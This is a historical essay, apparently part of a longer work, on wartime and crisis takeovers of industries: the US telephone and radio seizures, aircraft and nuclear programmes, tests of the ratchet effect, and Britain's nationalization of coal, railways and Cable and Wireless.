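The government had promised to cover the companies' losses. In November 1919, Burleson reported a total cost of $14,418,237 to Wilson, according to a cable in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Age (*American Post Offices*, 1919). Purple Motes breaks this down into $9.2 million for the Bell System and $5.2 million for the other telephone and telegraph companies. Janson and Yoo put the total at just over $13 million, and add that AT&T alone had been owed $13 million but gave up $4 million of it to settle quickly. In *Deficiency appropriation, government operation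 of the telegraph and telephone systems* (1920), the Treasury asked Congress to cover the shortfall.

This was a little over 1 percent of what the railroads cost. It is also a poor measure of how well the Post Office managed the lines. Kingsbury, who had no reason to protect Burleson's reputation, told Congress that the government lost money because it raised rates later than its costs rose. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919. Britain's telephone service, which had been state-run for years, also expected a deficit of £426,000 for 1918–19, according to Hansard (1919).

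### Why the government let go

Burleson intended to keep the wires under government control. On November 29, 1918, less than three weeks after the armistice, he drafted a statement for Wilson asking Congress to continue that control and arrange to buy the companies. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (1918), he valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion, the other telephone companies' at no more than $400 million and the telegraph companies' at no more than $185 million. The government could borrow more cheaply than the companies could, and he calculated that the savings on interest and dividends would pay for the purchase in about 25 years.

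In the draft, Burleson argued that other governments ran their countries' telephones, that competing lines were wasteful and that every home should have a telephone. None of these reasons depended on the war, and the draft did not mention spies, strikes or military secrets.

Two weeks later the chairman of the House post office committee introduced a resolution to start negotiating purchases. The committee held hearings in January 1919, and a majority concluded that the companies should get their lines back at the end of the year. By the time Congress held more hearings in May and June, the main question was how soon to return the lines. AT&T and the independents had asked for their property back, and state regulators wanted their powers back. The head of an association of Western Union employees testified that his members, "unlike the railroad workers", strongly preferred private control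 because they expected better wages from a company than from Burleson. Even Burleson's deputy did not oppose the return. Congress passed the necessary law in the summer, and the lines went back to their owners at midnight on July 31, 1919.

Ending the takeover in July 1919 was a political decision, not a legal requirement. The original resolution allowed government control until the countries at war had exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty, and the Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles. Wilson could legally have kept the telephones long after July 1919.

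Janson and Yoo ask why the government gave up the wires after a year, when it had finally obtained them and Postmaster General Burleson was determined to keep them. Part of their answer is that using the war to justify the takeover limited what Burleson could do afterwards. To get the resolution through, its sponsors had promised that government control would be temporary, and Aswell had specifically denied any intention of making it permanent. The end of the fighting removed the only reason for the takeover that Congress had accepted. Burleson then needed a majority that supported public ownership on its merits. He had never had one, and his year in charge had turned users, unions and state regulators against him.

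Janson and Yoo also point to the industry's need for capital. Kingsbury testified that each new telephone required an investment of about $150 and that AT&T had installed 168,000 of them in the first quarter of 1919. That is about $25 million in three months, when the company was paying close to 7 percent to borrow. A private company can sell shares to investors willing to take a risk, while a government has to raise the money from taxes, customers or debt. Janson and Yoo conclude that public operation works best where the technology is stable and the network is already built.

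This seems sensible as advice but less convincing as an explanation of what happened in 1919. Burleson answered that the government could borrow more cheaply, and most other countries kept their telephones publicly owned for decades despite needing capital for them. The loss of political support alone seems enough to explain the outcome. Capital would have mattered more if Congress had kept the lines and then had to find about $100 million a year to extend them. The point may apply more strongly to frontier AI, which changes faster and needs far more money than telephones did.

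### What outlasted the takeover

AT&T benefited from the year of federal control. The law that returned the lines kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four months, and AT&T kept the connection charge introduced as a war measure. Burleson had also set uniform long-distance rates nationwide, so callers in cities, where service cost less to provide, helped pay for rural service. State regulators later copied the idea for local rates.

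The takeover also helped AT&T recover its dominance. Burleson considered competition between telephone companies wasteful, and within weeks of taking control he ordered them to proceed with plans to merge. He put Kingsbury, who had signed AT&T's promise not to buy its competitors, on the two-man committee to negotiate the mergers. He approved 34 consolidations of competing systems. The Bell System's purchases of telephone lines had fallen after 1913 but jumped in 1918, then dropped again once government control ended. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws, and by 1934 the Bell System had 80 percent of the market.

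Janson and Yoo consider the government one of the main causes of this monopoly. They argue convincingly that historians have overlooked Burleson's part in it, but the trend did not start with him. Bell's purchases had already risen in 1917, after the independents themselves proposed trading territory with AT&T, and the independents also asked for the 1921 law. AT&T would probably have regained its dominance without the takeover, though perhaps more slowly.

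The federal government kept much less. Higgs argues that later governments can reuse powers that courts upheld in an emergency, but *Dakota Central* did not have that effect. In 1930 the Supreme Court required regulators to separate local from interstate telephone service when setting rates, and in 1934 Congress denied the new Federal Communications Commission authority over rates within a state. The railroads had lost the same argument, and federal regulators could override the states on local rail rates. Janson and Yoo suspect that the Post Office's poor record made lawmakers wary of federal control over telephones, and that judges who had upheld Burleson's rates as a war measure felt less able to uphold similar powers in peacetime.

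The episode did the most damage to the cause of public ownership. Members of Congress kept proposing it during the 1920s, but it never again had serious support, and Republicans boasted in their 1920 platform of having returned the wires to private hands. A year of telephone service under Burleson seems to have made people less tolerant of government control, contrary to Higgs's expectation that people who have lived under emergency controls become more tolerant of them.

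## What states kept of radio, aircraft and nuclear fission after the wars

The US Post Office had only rented the telephone lines during the First World War, so it could end its control by handing them back. The Navy, which ran radio during that war, had bought many of the stations, and this left Congress with a harder decision in 1919. In the Second World War the government paid for most of the new aircraft factories and built the atomic industry almost from nothing. Property that the government owned did not automatically pass into private hands when a war ended.

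### Radio

The standby power over radio was wider than the 1916 power over railroads, which covered only war. The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) required every station's license to say that the president could close the station, or let a government department use it, "in time of war or public peril or disaster". The owners would receive just compensation.

President Wilson first took over radio stations while the United States was still neutral. In September 1914, a month after war broke out in Europe, the Navy took control of a German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, to stop it from sending coded military messages. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken 1985) describes a less straightforward case at Sayville, on Long Island, where an American subsidiary of the German company Telefunken had installed a stronger transmitter. The secretary of commerce decided that this made it a new station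 and refused to license it. The Navy took over the station in July 1915, supposedly to keep it from standing idle. Commercial messages to and from Germany brought in almost $1 million in 1916.

In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years and to license no more. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, a chapter of a history of Navy radio, reports that Daniels wanted the stations in government hands before there was any sign of war. A more limited bill, already before the House, would have let the Navy compete for commercial messages and buy coastal stations from willing owners, and would have let the president take over stations even when there was no emergency.

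American Marconi, a British-controlled company that dominated commercial radio in the United States, led the opposition to the bill. It objected that the government would set its prices while competing with it for customers. The committee was still considering the bill when the United States broke off relations with Germany, and officials turned to other business.

The war then gave Daniels the control over radio that Congress had not given him. Wilson's order of April 6, 1917, printed as the U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), gave the government exclusive use of any radio station the Navy needed and let the Navy close the others. Aitken counted 67 private coastal stations. The Navy closed about 28 of them and ran the rest alongside its own.

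The Navy's wartime control of radio stations would end with the emergency, but it would keep any stations it bought. In 1918 it bought the stations and patents of Federal Telegraph, a California company whose transmitters British Marconi was thought to want. It also set out to buy the radio sets on merchant ships, most of which American Marconi owned and leased out. American Marconi refused to sell them unless the Navy also took its coastal stations, which would be useless without ships to communicate with. The Navy agreed, and on November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the armistice, it bought 45 coastal stations and 330 ship stations for $1.45 million without authorization from Congress.

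Officially, the Navy was put in charge of radio on the government's new merchant ships to keep separate equipment orders from conflicting. Howeth (1963), in *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I*, writes that the real motive was to weaken American Marconi and strengthen the case for a government monopoly. Howeth was a retired Navy captain who generally admired what the Navy did for radio, so he had little reason to invent this. Navy Secretary Daniels used the war much as Postmaster General Burleson did, but was more careful to acquire things he could keep.

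In December 1918 Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of using public money to force a monopoly on the country after the committee had refused to approve one. The Republicans had just won both houses, and according to Aitken, government operation of the telegraph had made public ownership unpopular in both parties. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill. Aitken thinks Daniels might have won the coastal stations if he had not also asked for the powerful stations that could reach across oceans.

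Most of the Navy's radio officers then gave up on public ownership and concentrated on keeping the British out. British Marconi had offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 powerful long-distance transmitters. In April 1919 two officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the talks (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*). The company had spent over $1 million developing the transmitter, which now had no buyer, so the officers encouraged it to start a radio company. They also helped draft an agreement in which the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. Daniels would not sign it without consulting Congress and the cabinet, and General Electric went ahead anyway.

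General Electric bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi. British Marconi was reluctant to sell but believed that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed in October 1919 and absorbed American Marconi's business and staff. Its rules required every director and officer to be an American citizen and allowed foreigners to vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. The board invited Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. He approved Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings.

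On March 1, 1920, the Navy returned the long-distance stations it had run but never bought to their legal owner, which was by then RCA. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and Congress let it carry private messages where commercial service was inadequate or absent, at first for two years and from 1927 permanently. The government also kept its standby power over radio. A later report to the U.S. Congress, on a bill to give the president similar power over wires, noted that the wartime authority over telephones and telegraphs was no longer in force, while the Communications Act of 1934 still covered radio. The Navy's influence over the industry did not last long. Within about two and a half years, RCA's chairman said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio.

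### Aircraft

By the time the United States entered the First World War, the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the basic airplane patents, and anyone else who built airplanes risked a lawsuit. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy the patents or take them by condemnation. The government did not need to do either, because that summer the manufacturers formed a patent pool with the government's encouragement. Members could use one another's patents for a fee of $200 per airplane, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss until each had received $2 million. The threat of condemnation probably made the two companies easier to persuade to join. The pool outlasted the war and ended only in 1975, after the Justice Department sued to break it up.

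The Navy also built an aircraft factory of its own in Philadelphia in 1917 and made airplanes there until 1945.

In the Second World War the government owned much more of the aircraft industry but ran very little of it. Companies did not want to pay for enormous factories that might be worthless after the war, so the government paid for most of the new plants, many of them through a federal agency called the Defense Plant Corporation, and had private firms run them. Ford, for example, built bombers in a government-owned plant at Willow Run, Michigan. This reversed the arrangement on the railroads, where the government had operated privately owned property. No existing owner lost control of a business, so the government's ownership of the plants did not amount to a takeover.

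The US government seized a few aircraft companies, usually for a short time. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was badly behind on its orders, and handed it to new managers about a month later.

Britain took over some firms permanently. The Ministry of Aircraft Production was unhappy with the management of Short Brothers, which made the Stirling bomber, and in March 1943 the government used a wartime defense regulation to acquire the company's shares. In 1944 the state bought Power Jets, a small company that the engineer Frank Whittle had helped found to develop his jet engine, for £135,500. Whittle had suggested nationalizing the whole jet engine industry, and he was dismayed when the government took only his company and left the larger engine makers, which had learned a great deal from his work, privately owned. In 1946 the government moved Power Jets' research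 to a state establishment that was not supposed to compete with those firms, and many of Whittle's engineers resigned.

After 1945 the American government sold or leased most of its surplus aircraft plants, often for far less than they had cost. Kaiser-Frazer, for example, made cars at Willow Run. A 1948 law let the government hold some factories in reserve and sell others on condition that they stayed available for defense work. The government also kept a few outright, including the Fort Worth plant where Lockheed Martin now builds F-35 fighters. The British government had bought the shares in Short Brothers, so it did not have to give the company back when the war ended. It kept control until 1989, when it sold the company to Bombardier of Canada.

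### Nuclear fission

The US government started paying for fission research two years before it entered the war, but spent little at first. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium in October 1939, after Einstein's warning reached him. The committee's first grant was $6,000 for materials for an experiment. Civilian research agencies expanded the work in 1940 and 1941. The Army took charge in the summer of 1942, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion.

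The Army had very little to seize, because no American company made plutonium or enriched uranium on a useful scale. It built an industry instead, chiefly at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, along with a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Private firms did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army also bought its ore commercially, including some 1,200 tons that a Belgian mining company had stored on Staten Island.

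Canada had a private uranium company, Eldorado, which owned a mine and a refinery. The government expropriated it in 1944 and kept it as a state company until the late 1980s. The contrast with the United States suggests that the American bomb project involved no takeover during the war mainly because there was no industry to take over.

The United States took its strongest measure a year after the fighting ended, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. It also barred patents on nuclear weapons and on methods of making fissionable material. Its secrecy rules covered information about these subjects even if a private researcher had discovered it independently. Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the monopoly,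 and hardly anyone proposed leaving the technology to private companies.

The ban on private activity came in peacetime, which fits poorly with the claim that states reach the highest level of control only during an emergency. However, the war had created everything the ban covered, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown why it might be needed.

By 1954 the US government's nuclear monopoly protected less than it once had, because the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under license. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. In 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability for accidents, because private insurers would not cover the full risk. The government enriched the country's uranium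 until it sold that business in 1998.

Unlike reactors, nuclear weapons had only one lawful American customer, the government, so no company lost sales to the state monopoly. A bomb that a company lost or sold could destroy a city anywhere, whereas a reactor accident might devastate the region around it. The Cold War began before the wartime arrangements had ended, so the danger that justified state control remained. Since 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has forbidden the United States to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone.

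The lack of a civilian use cannot fully explain why the US government kept control of nuclear explosives. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission tested whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas. In 1967 it and the El Paso Natural Gas Company set one off underground in New Mexico, but the commission kept control of the explosive.

Over about fifty years, the government opened ownership of reactors, fuel and enrichment to companies. It kept the weapons, the material inside them and the secrecy rules. Companies and universities still run its weapons laboratories and factories as contractors.

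### Tests of the ratchet effect

A few industries are too small a sample to show whether wars generally leave the state larger, as Higgs claims they do. Economists have mostly tested his claim with data on public spending, which governments have long recorded.

In the classic British study, *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (1961), Peacock and Wiseman adjusted government spending between 1890 and 1955 for prices and population. Spending jumped during each world war and then fell back, but settled at a higher level than before. They called this displacement.

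Higher spending after a war could reflect the war's direct costs, so Peacock and Wiseman excluded interest on the national debt, war pensions, compensation for war damage and all defense spending. The remaining civilian spending, at 1900 prices, rose from £3.9 per person in 1910 to £6.8 in 1928, and from £9.7 in 1938 to £15.5 in 1950. National output per person grew by about 9 percent over the first period and by less than 2 percent over the second. This is rather good evidence that spending stayed higher for reasons other than those costs. However, civilian spending per person also rose by more than 40 percent between 1928 and 1938, when Britain was at peace.

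Peacock and Wiseman thought people put up with higher taxes in a crisis and then get used to them, so the government can afterwards afford programs it had wanted all along. Their account differs from Higgs's, in which officials command resources partly because taxes are too visible. Both could be true, since a government in a large war needs as much money and steel as it can get.

Later work over longer periods gives less support to the idea of displacement, in which war raises government spending and it stays higher afterward. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) covers Britain from 1830 and Sweden from 1800, both to 2006. In both countries, government spending as a share of the economy stayed higher after the First World War. After the Second World War, displacement appears in Britain only if one ignores the existing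 upward trend. In Sweden, spending grew so fast in the 1950s and 1960s that it would have hidden any effect of the war.

Durevall and Henrekson conclude that the ratchet effect is not a general cause of government growth. Part of their evidence doesn't bear on Higgs's claim, though, because they formally test whether the government's share of the economy rises more in ordinary recessions than it falls in booms. A government could show no such pattern and still keep the powers it gained in a war. Tests for structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in how a series behaves, are more relevant to Higgs's claim. British figures since 1836 show four such breaks in the spending share, two of which coincide with major upheavals.

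For the United States, the Second World War supports the idea of a ratchet more strongly than the First, whose institutional legacy Rockoff considers limited. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) starts from a 2016 study by Beetsma and co-authors, who found that federal transfers, such as pensions and benefits, fell when defense spending rose but grew by more when it came down again. They argue that the Depression had made voters want more redistribution and that the war then built the tax system that could pay for it. Federal tax revenue rose from 9.8 percent of GDP in 1941 to 17.3 percent in 1943, and was still 14.7 percent in 1946.

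Granese and colleagues reran the analysis separately for years of strong and weak economic growth. They confirmed the ratchet but found that it depends on the economy. When growth was strong, defense cuts led to lasting increases in transfers and revenue. When growth was weak, increases in defense spending came with higher transfers and lower revenue. The American evidence therefore suggests that a war can increase the revenue a state is able to collect, but that how the money is used depends a good deal on conditions in the peace that follows.

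The economist Tyler Cowen offered Sweden as a counterexample to the theory that wars and other emergencies enlarge the state. It stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, found this convincing for years, until he saw the figures he published on Econlib (2014). Sweden evidently spent heavily to stay neutral in the Second World War. Its government spending as a share of output rose by 25 percentage points during the war, compared with 35 in the United States.

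Cowen replied that this only made the theory look worse, because Sweden had gone through a wartime crisis and then returned to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend had become steeper in the 1930s and that spending fell only part of the way back after the war. This is hard to settle from the figures, because the answer depends on the year in which one starts the trend. But the Swedish case shows that a country can have a wartime emergency without being at war, which makes neutral countries a poor control group.

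In his History News Network article, Higgs replies that such tests measure only spending, not the government's scope and power. He also objects to critics who reject the theory because it does not fit every crisis in every country.

The three industries support him on the first point. RCA's limits on foreign shareholders and the ban on patenting nuclear weapons cost the Treasury nothing. The aircraft plants cost billions of dollars but left the government with fairly little power over the companies that ran them. Spending is therefore a very poor guide to which industries the government controlled most.

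But the reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because a supporter can nearly always find some power that survived a crisis. A fair test would list every power a government gained in a war and count how many it still had ten or twenty years later. The list would have to include Burleson's control of the telephones as well as the monopoly on the atomic bomb.

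## Why Britain nationalized after the Second World War and not after the First

Britain put its railways and coal mines under state control in both world wars. It returned them to their owners after the First and bought them after the Second. War alone cannot explain the difference, because it brought state control both times. Several other things changed between 1921 and 1946, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

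### Handing back the railways and mines

The government took control of the railways in August 1914 under an 1871 law. It guaranteed the companies their prewar income and left their own general managers to run the lines as one system. It was slower to take over coal. In November 1916 it gave the Board of Trade power to take over mines, and used that power first in South Wales. Hansard (1916), the official record of Parliament, shows an MP urging a takeover there to eliminate war profits and prevent strikes. The other coalfields followed in March 1917. Under the terms set out in Hansard (1934), an owner could keep his prewar level of profit plus 5 percent of anything above it, and the government topped up the profits of owners who fell short.

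Permanent public ownership looked quite likely at first. Winston Churchill, then minister of munitions, told voters in December 1918 that the government had decided to nationalize the railways. But in 1919 ministers dropped a clause that would have let them buy the companies, and the Railways Act of 1921 merged some 120 railways into four large private ones.

The miners came closer to getting nationalization. Early in 1919 they threatened a national strike, and the government responded by setting up a commission under a judge, John Sankey. According to the TUC, the British trade union federation, ministers let the miners' union nominate half the members to avert the strike. Sankey's interim report declared that the existing system of ownership "stands condemned". In June a majority of the commission accepted state ownership of the mines in principle, though its members signed several conflicting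 reports.

In August 1919 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, accepted that the coal industry needed unifying but refused to have the state buy and run the mines. He argued that Sankey expected state ownership to bring only one benefit, greater harmony between miners and their employers (Hansard, 1919). Sankey had paired state ownership with a scheme to delay strikes until councils had inquired into the dispute. The miners wanted nationalization but rejected the scheme, so Lloyd George thought the case for buying the mines had collapsed.

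His alternative pleased neither the miners nor the owners, as Austen Chamberlain conceded in Hansard (1921), and Parliament enacted only some of the points that most of the commission agreed on. By then coal prices had slumped, and the government stood to lose a great deal of money because it guaranteed profits. It ended control on March 31, 1921. Australian Mining Review's *Britain’s nationalisation experiment* describes ministers as moving quickly to avoid the potential losses.

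### Coal

The industry had shrunk badly by the time Parliament debated it again. Lord Jowitt, the lord chancellor, gave the figures in a speech of May 1946 in Hansard (1946):

| | 1924 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 1,172,000 | 694,000 |
| Pits | 2,718 | 1,634 |
| Output (million tons) | 267 | 174 |
| Tons per person per year | 228 | 250 |

Coal output per person had barely risen despite a lot of new machinery. Jowitt cited figures from the Reid Report, a study of the industry by mining engineers, showing that a British miner produced 23 hundredweight a shift, compared with 31 in the Ruhr, 33 in the Netherlands and 37 in Poland. Young men were also avoiding the pits. When a former minister asked some 400 miners at a village meeting who had sent a son down the mine, one man raised his hand.

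Jowitt argued for nationalization on the grounds that the mines had to be reorganized as a whole and that private owners would never do it. Between 850 and 900 separate businesses were mining the coal. Governments had encouraged them to merge since the 1920s, and in 1930 Parliament set up a commission that could force them to, but it had not completed any compulsory mergers. Prosperous companies did not want to join weak ones, which were themselves reluctant to agree terms while business was bad.

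The Reid engineers shared this diagnosis, but they recommended mergers under a central authority rather than state ownership. Jowitt replied that another such authority would fail as the last one had. This seems a fair answer, though a government with a large majority could have given a new authority much stronger powers. He also argued that only public ownership could improve relations with the miners, as Sankey had hoped it would in 1919.

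The Coal Industry Nationalisation Act of 1946 gave a new National Coal Board a monopoly of mining from January 1, 1947. An arbitration tribunal set the price of the main colliery assets at £164.66 million (Hansard 1950). Coke ovens, houses and other property brought the final total to £388 million (Hansard 1973). The government paid mostly in its own bonds and restricted their sale, which the opposition disliked more than the rest of the terms. Mulder, describing the international wave of nationalizations in the late 1940s, notes that paying in bonds suited governments because inflation reduced the real cost of the interest.

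### Railways

The government controlled the four railway companies during the Second World War and paid them a fixed rent of £38 million a year. Heavy traffic and too few repairs left the system in poor condition. Alfred Barnes, the transport minister, told Parliament that the London and North Eastern Railway's locomotives were on average more than 32 years old (Hansard, 1946). Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, called the whole system "a very poor bag of physical assets" (Hansard, 1946).

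Anthony Eden, for the opposition, objected that the railways had performed astonishingly well under the strain of war. According to The Spectator's *The Transport Bill* (1946), he also pointed out that the government was exporting locomotives the railways needed and sending steel elsewhere. The state had helped wear out the railways and was now citing their condition as a reason to nationalize them, much as American officials had helped cause the congestion that led to federal control in 1917.

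Barnes mainly wanted to run rail, road haulage and canals as one system. Money and steel were short, and he thought that if separate companies competed for them, the weakest lines would lose out, even where industry depended most on those lines. He refused the companies' request for an inquiry because there had already been about twenty since the First World War.

Compensation caused a fiercer argument than the principle of nationalization. The government based the price on what railway shares had fetched on the Stock Exchange, either in early November 1946 or in the six months before the 1945 election, whichever was higher. Including the canals and London's public transport, the total came to £1,065 million, again in government bonds. The yearly income of shareholders in the four railway companies would fall from about £40 million to £22.75 million. Dalton argued that the new income carried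 no risk, while some railway shares had paid nothing for years, and that wartime earnings could not last once lorries were competing freely for freight.

W. S. Morrison, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that Parliament was acting as both buyer and valuer. He argued that the few shares traded in a week were a poor guide to the value of a whole company, and that fear of nationalization had already pushed the price down. His best evidence was Short Brothers, the aircraft maker that the government took over in 1943. The Treasury had offered shareholders the market price of 29 shillings and 3 pence, but an arbitrator later awarded 41 shillings and 9 pence, or 43 percent more. Dalton could reply that he had picked dates when prices were high, but he still gave the railway shareholders no arbitrator, although the coal owners had one. The Transport Act passed in 1947, and the railways became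 state property on January 1, 1948.

### Cable and Wireless

Britain nationalized Cable and Wireless even though the company was not derelict or failing. It owned 155,000 miles of undersea telegraph cable and operated 140 wireless circuits, according to *Control of Cable and Wireless* in Papers Past. The push to nationalize it came largely from India and the Dominions, the self-governing Commonwealth countries such as Canada and Australia.

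Cable and Wireless was already partly a public body. The New Zealand Government's *British Commonwealth Telecommunications System* (1946) traces the company to 1928, when long-distance radio was taking business from the cables. The Commonwealth governments merged the cable and radio services so that radio would not ruin the cables, which had military value. The British government approved two of the company's directors, and an imperial committee had some power over its rates. After trade collapsed in the 1930s and foreign radio services cut into its revenue, a 1938 deal gave the company relief and made the government a shareholder.

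The Dominions resented having a London company with private shareholders dominate their communications. The war made the company's dominance harder to sustain, because some cable routes failed and several Dominions opened direct radio links to the United States. In 1944 their representatives on the imperial council called for publicly owned corporations in each country. The British wartime coalition feared that this would leave the network without central direction, and early in 1945 it sent Lord Reith, a former head of the BBC and a director of the company, around the Commonwealth to find a compromise.

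Reith asked each government whether it would accept a reformed private company. All but one dismissed the idea, and that one said it would support the others. The Dominions were also unwilling to help pay for the cables while the company owned them, as Lord Pakenham explained when he introduced the bill in the Lords (Hansard, *Cable and Wireless Bill*, 1946). A Commonwealth conference in July 1945 unanimously recommended public ownership, and the new Labour government adopted the plan that November.

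Dalton presented the bill as a "Socialist advance" as well as a practical measure for the empire. Reith disagreed and told the Lords that a Conservative government would have introduced much the same bill. He had designed the scheme and had reason to present it as uncontroversial, but the Conservatives' decision not to force a vote supports him. The Spectator's *Cable and Wireless* (1946) attributes that decision to the Dominions' wishes. The party still had objections. Oliver Lyttelton, a former Conservative minister, predicted friction between the partner governments and warned that foreign countries might copy Britain and seize the company's stations on their soil.

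The shares passed to the Treasury on January 1, 1947. Two years later a tribunal set the compensation at £32.2 million. The government paid it in bonds, with 3 percent interest for the delay (Hansard, 1949). The Post Office took the assets in Britain, while the company went on running services abroad under state ownership. Public ownership did not preserve the imperial network for long. *The Bermuda Agreement on telecommunications 1945* (Collins, 2012) describes how the partners increasingly pursued their own interests and American firms entered markets that had been closed to them.

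### What had changed by 1945

For coal and the railways, the conditions that people usually cite to explain nationalization compare as follows:

| Condition | After the First World War | After the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime state control | Yes | Yes |
| Worn-out railways | Yes | Yes |
| Official advice to nationalize the mines | Yes, from a divided commission | No, mergers under a central authority |
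| Record of private mergers | Mostly untried | Failure in coal; four weak railway companies |
| Demand for coal | Slump by 1921 | Severe shortage |
| House of Commons | Coalition that relied on Conservatives | Large Labour majority |

Worn-out assets and wartime control were present both times, so neither is enough to explain why Britain nationalized only after the Second World War. Wartime control did provide useful experience, and Barnes said that officials had managed larger tasks during the war than the one he was proposing. But Jowitt drew nearly the opposite lesson from coal in the First World War, when the state had guaranteed profits without really running the mines, which he called "a vicious system". A bad experience of partial control can support either full ownership or leaving the industry alone, and British governments drew both conclusions.

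Expert advice is also a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the official case for nationalizing the mines was stronger in 1919 than in 1945. But by 1945 there were fewer untried alternatives. Between the wars, governments had tried mergers, price controls and limits on output, and the coal industry had kept declining. Millward and Singleton (1995), in *The Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950*, explain how many well-informed and moderate groups came to believe that public ownership of some industries would bring economic benefits. *All for a good lost clause*, a Times Higher Education review of two books on the subject by Robert Millward and his co-authors, similarly presents nationalization less as a move toward socialism than as a way out of the difficulties that earlier policies had left.

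Conservatives had already accepted some public ownership in peacetime. A Conservative-dominated government created London's public transport board in 1933, and another nationalized underground coal in 1938. Until then, landlords had owned the coal and charged the mining companies a royalty. The UK Data Service counts more than 26,000 compensation claims from 13,000 owners.

The economist James Meade, who advised the government, suggested that an industry was suited to nationalization if a few firms dominated it, it needed a lot of capital, or it was old and in decline. The railways met all three tests fairly well. Coal had hundreds of companies and qualified mostly because it was in decline, while Cable and Wireless was a near-monopoly in reasonably good condition. No single economic test applies to all three industries.

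Labour's victory in the 1945 election seems to have been necessary for the nationalization of coal and the railways, at least when it happened. Labour had promised to nationalize both and won a majority of 146 seats, while in 1918 it had won only 57 seats. The Conservatives opposed both bills and wanted a central authority for coal. If they had won, they would probably have nationalized Cable and Wireless and left the mines and railways in private hands under closer supervision.

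After the Conservatives returned to power in 1951, they sold steel and road haulage but kept the other nationalized industries, and the boundary between public and private industry hardly moved until the 1980s (Millward and Singleton, *The ownership of British industry in the post-war era*, 1995). This could mean that they had come to accept the economic case for nationalization. It could also mean that they kept industries they would never have nationalized themselves because nobody wanted to buy assets such as old coal mines.

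The wartime rules for ending state control also mattered. In October 1943 Churchill, by then prime minister and still opposed to nationalization, promised that control of the mines would continue until Parliament settled their future, by agreement between the parties or after an election. Hugh Gaitskell, a junior minister, quoted the pledge back to the Conservatives in Hansard's *Coal Industry Nationalisation Bill*. Delay prolonged state control in Britain, whereas Burleson had needed a new majority in Congress to keep the American telephone lines. The owners never regained their mines between the war and nationalization, and the miners never had to be persuaded to accept a second upheaval.

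Market conditions also help explain the difference. In 1921 coal was a liability, and ministers were glad to give up control of it. In 1946 Britain could hardly meet its own need for coal, and its export trade of 70 million tons a year had gone. Labour had just won an election on nationalization and had little reason to hand the industry back during a shortage. People's Collection Wales' *'NC Bloody B'* calls nationalization "almost inevitable" after Labour's victory, given the industry's dismal interwar record, wartime control and the need for coal. That is plausible, but the shortage alone did not require state ownership, since wartime controls could have continued.

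### The sales and the return of the railways

Margaret Thatcher's government began selling Cable and Wireless in 1981 and sold its last shares in 1985. The coal industry stayed public until 1994, when the state sold the few deep mines that remained of the more than 1,400 it had acquired. The railways followed between 1994 and 1997. Railtrack received the track and stations, and other companies competed for temporary contracts to run the trains.

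Railtrack collapsed in 2001 and a not-for-profit company, Network Rail, replaced it. Official statisticians reclassified Network Rail as part of the public sector in 2014. The government also took over several passenger services whose private operators had failed or performed badly, and Scotland and Wales brought their main operators into public ownership.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising to bring the remaining rail services under contract to the central government into public operation. A law of November 2024 made public operation the rule as each contract ended. South Western Railway transferred in May 2025, c2c in July and Greater Anglia in October. West Midlands Trains was due to follow in February 2026 and Govia Thameslink in May, with the rest due by the end of 2027. A bill introduced in November 2025 was designed to put the track and the trains under one public body, Great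 British Railways.

This nationalization is narrower than the one in 1947. Private companies still own most of the trains and lease them to the operators, and private freight companies still use the lines. The nationalization also did not require a war. Ministers had a parliamentary majority, many passengers disliked the service, and the government avoided having to buy the companies by waiting for their contracts to run out.

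## Takeovers in financial crises, the pandemic and supply shortages

War did not trigger Britain's current return to publicly run trains, or many other takeovers of the past hundred years. Mulder, a historian at Cornell University, sorts the nationalizations of that period into four waves, only the second of which followed a war.

| Wave | What set it off | Monetary system | Prices | Main targets |
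|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1938 | The Great Depression | Gold standard breaking down | Falling | Banks, industry |
| 1945–1952 | The aftermath of the Second World War | Fixed exchange rates | Rising | Industry, utilities, transport |
| 1970–1979 | Decolonization, the end of fixed exchange rates, the oil crisis | Fixed rates breaking down | Rising | Energy, commodities |
| Since 2020 | Rivalry between states, commodity shocks, demand for minerals | Floating exchange rates | Rising | Commodities, utilities, mining |

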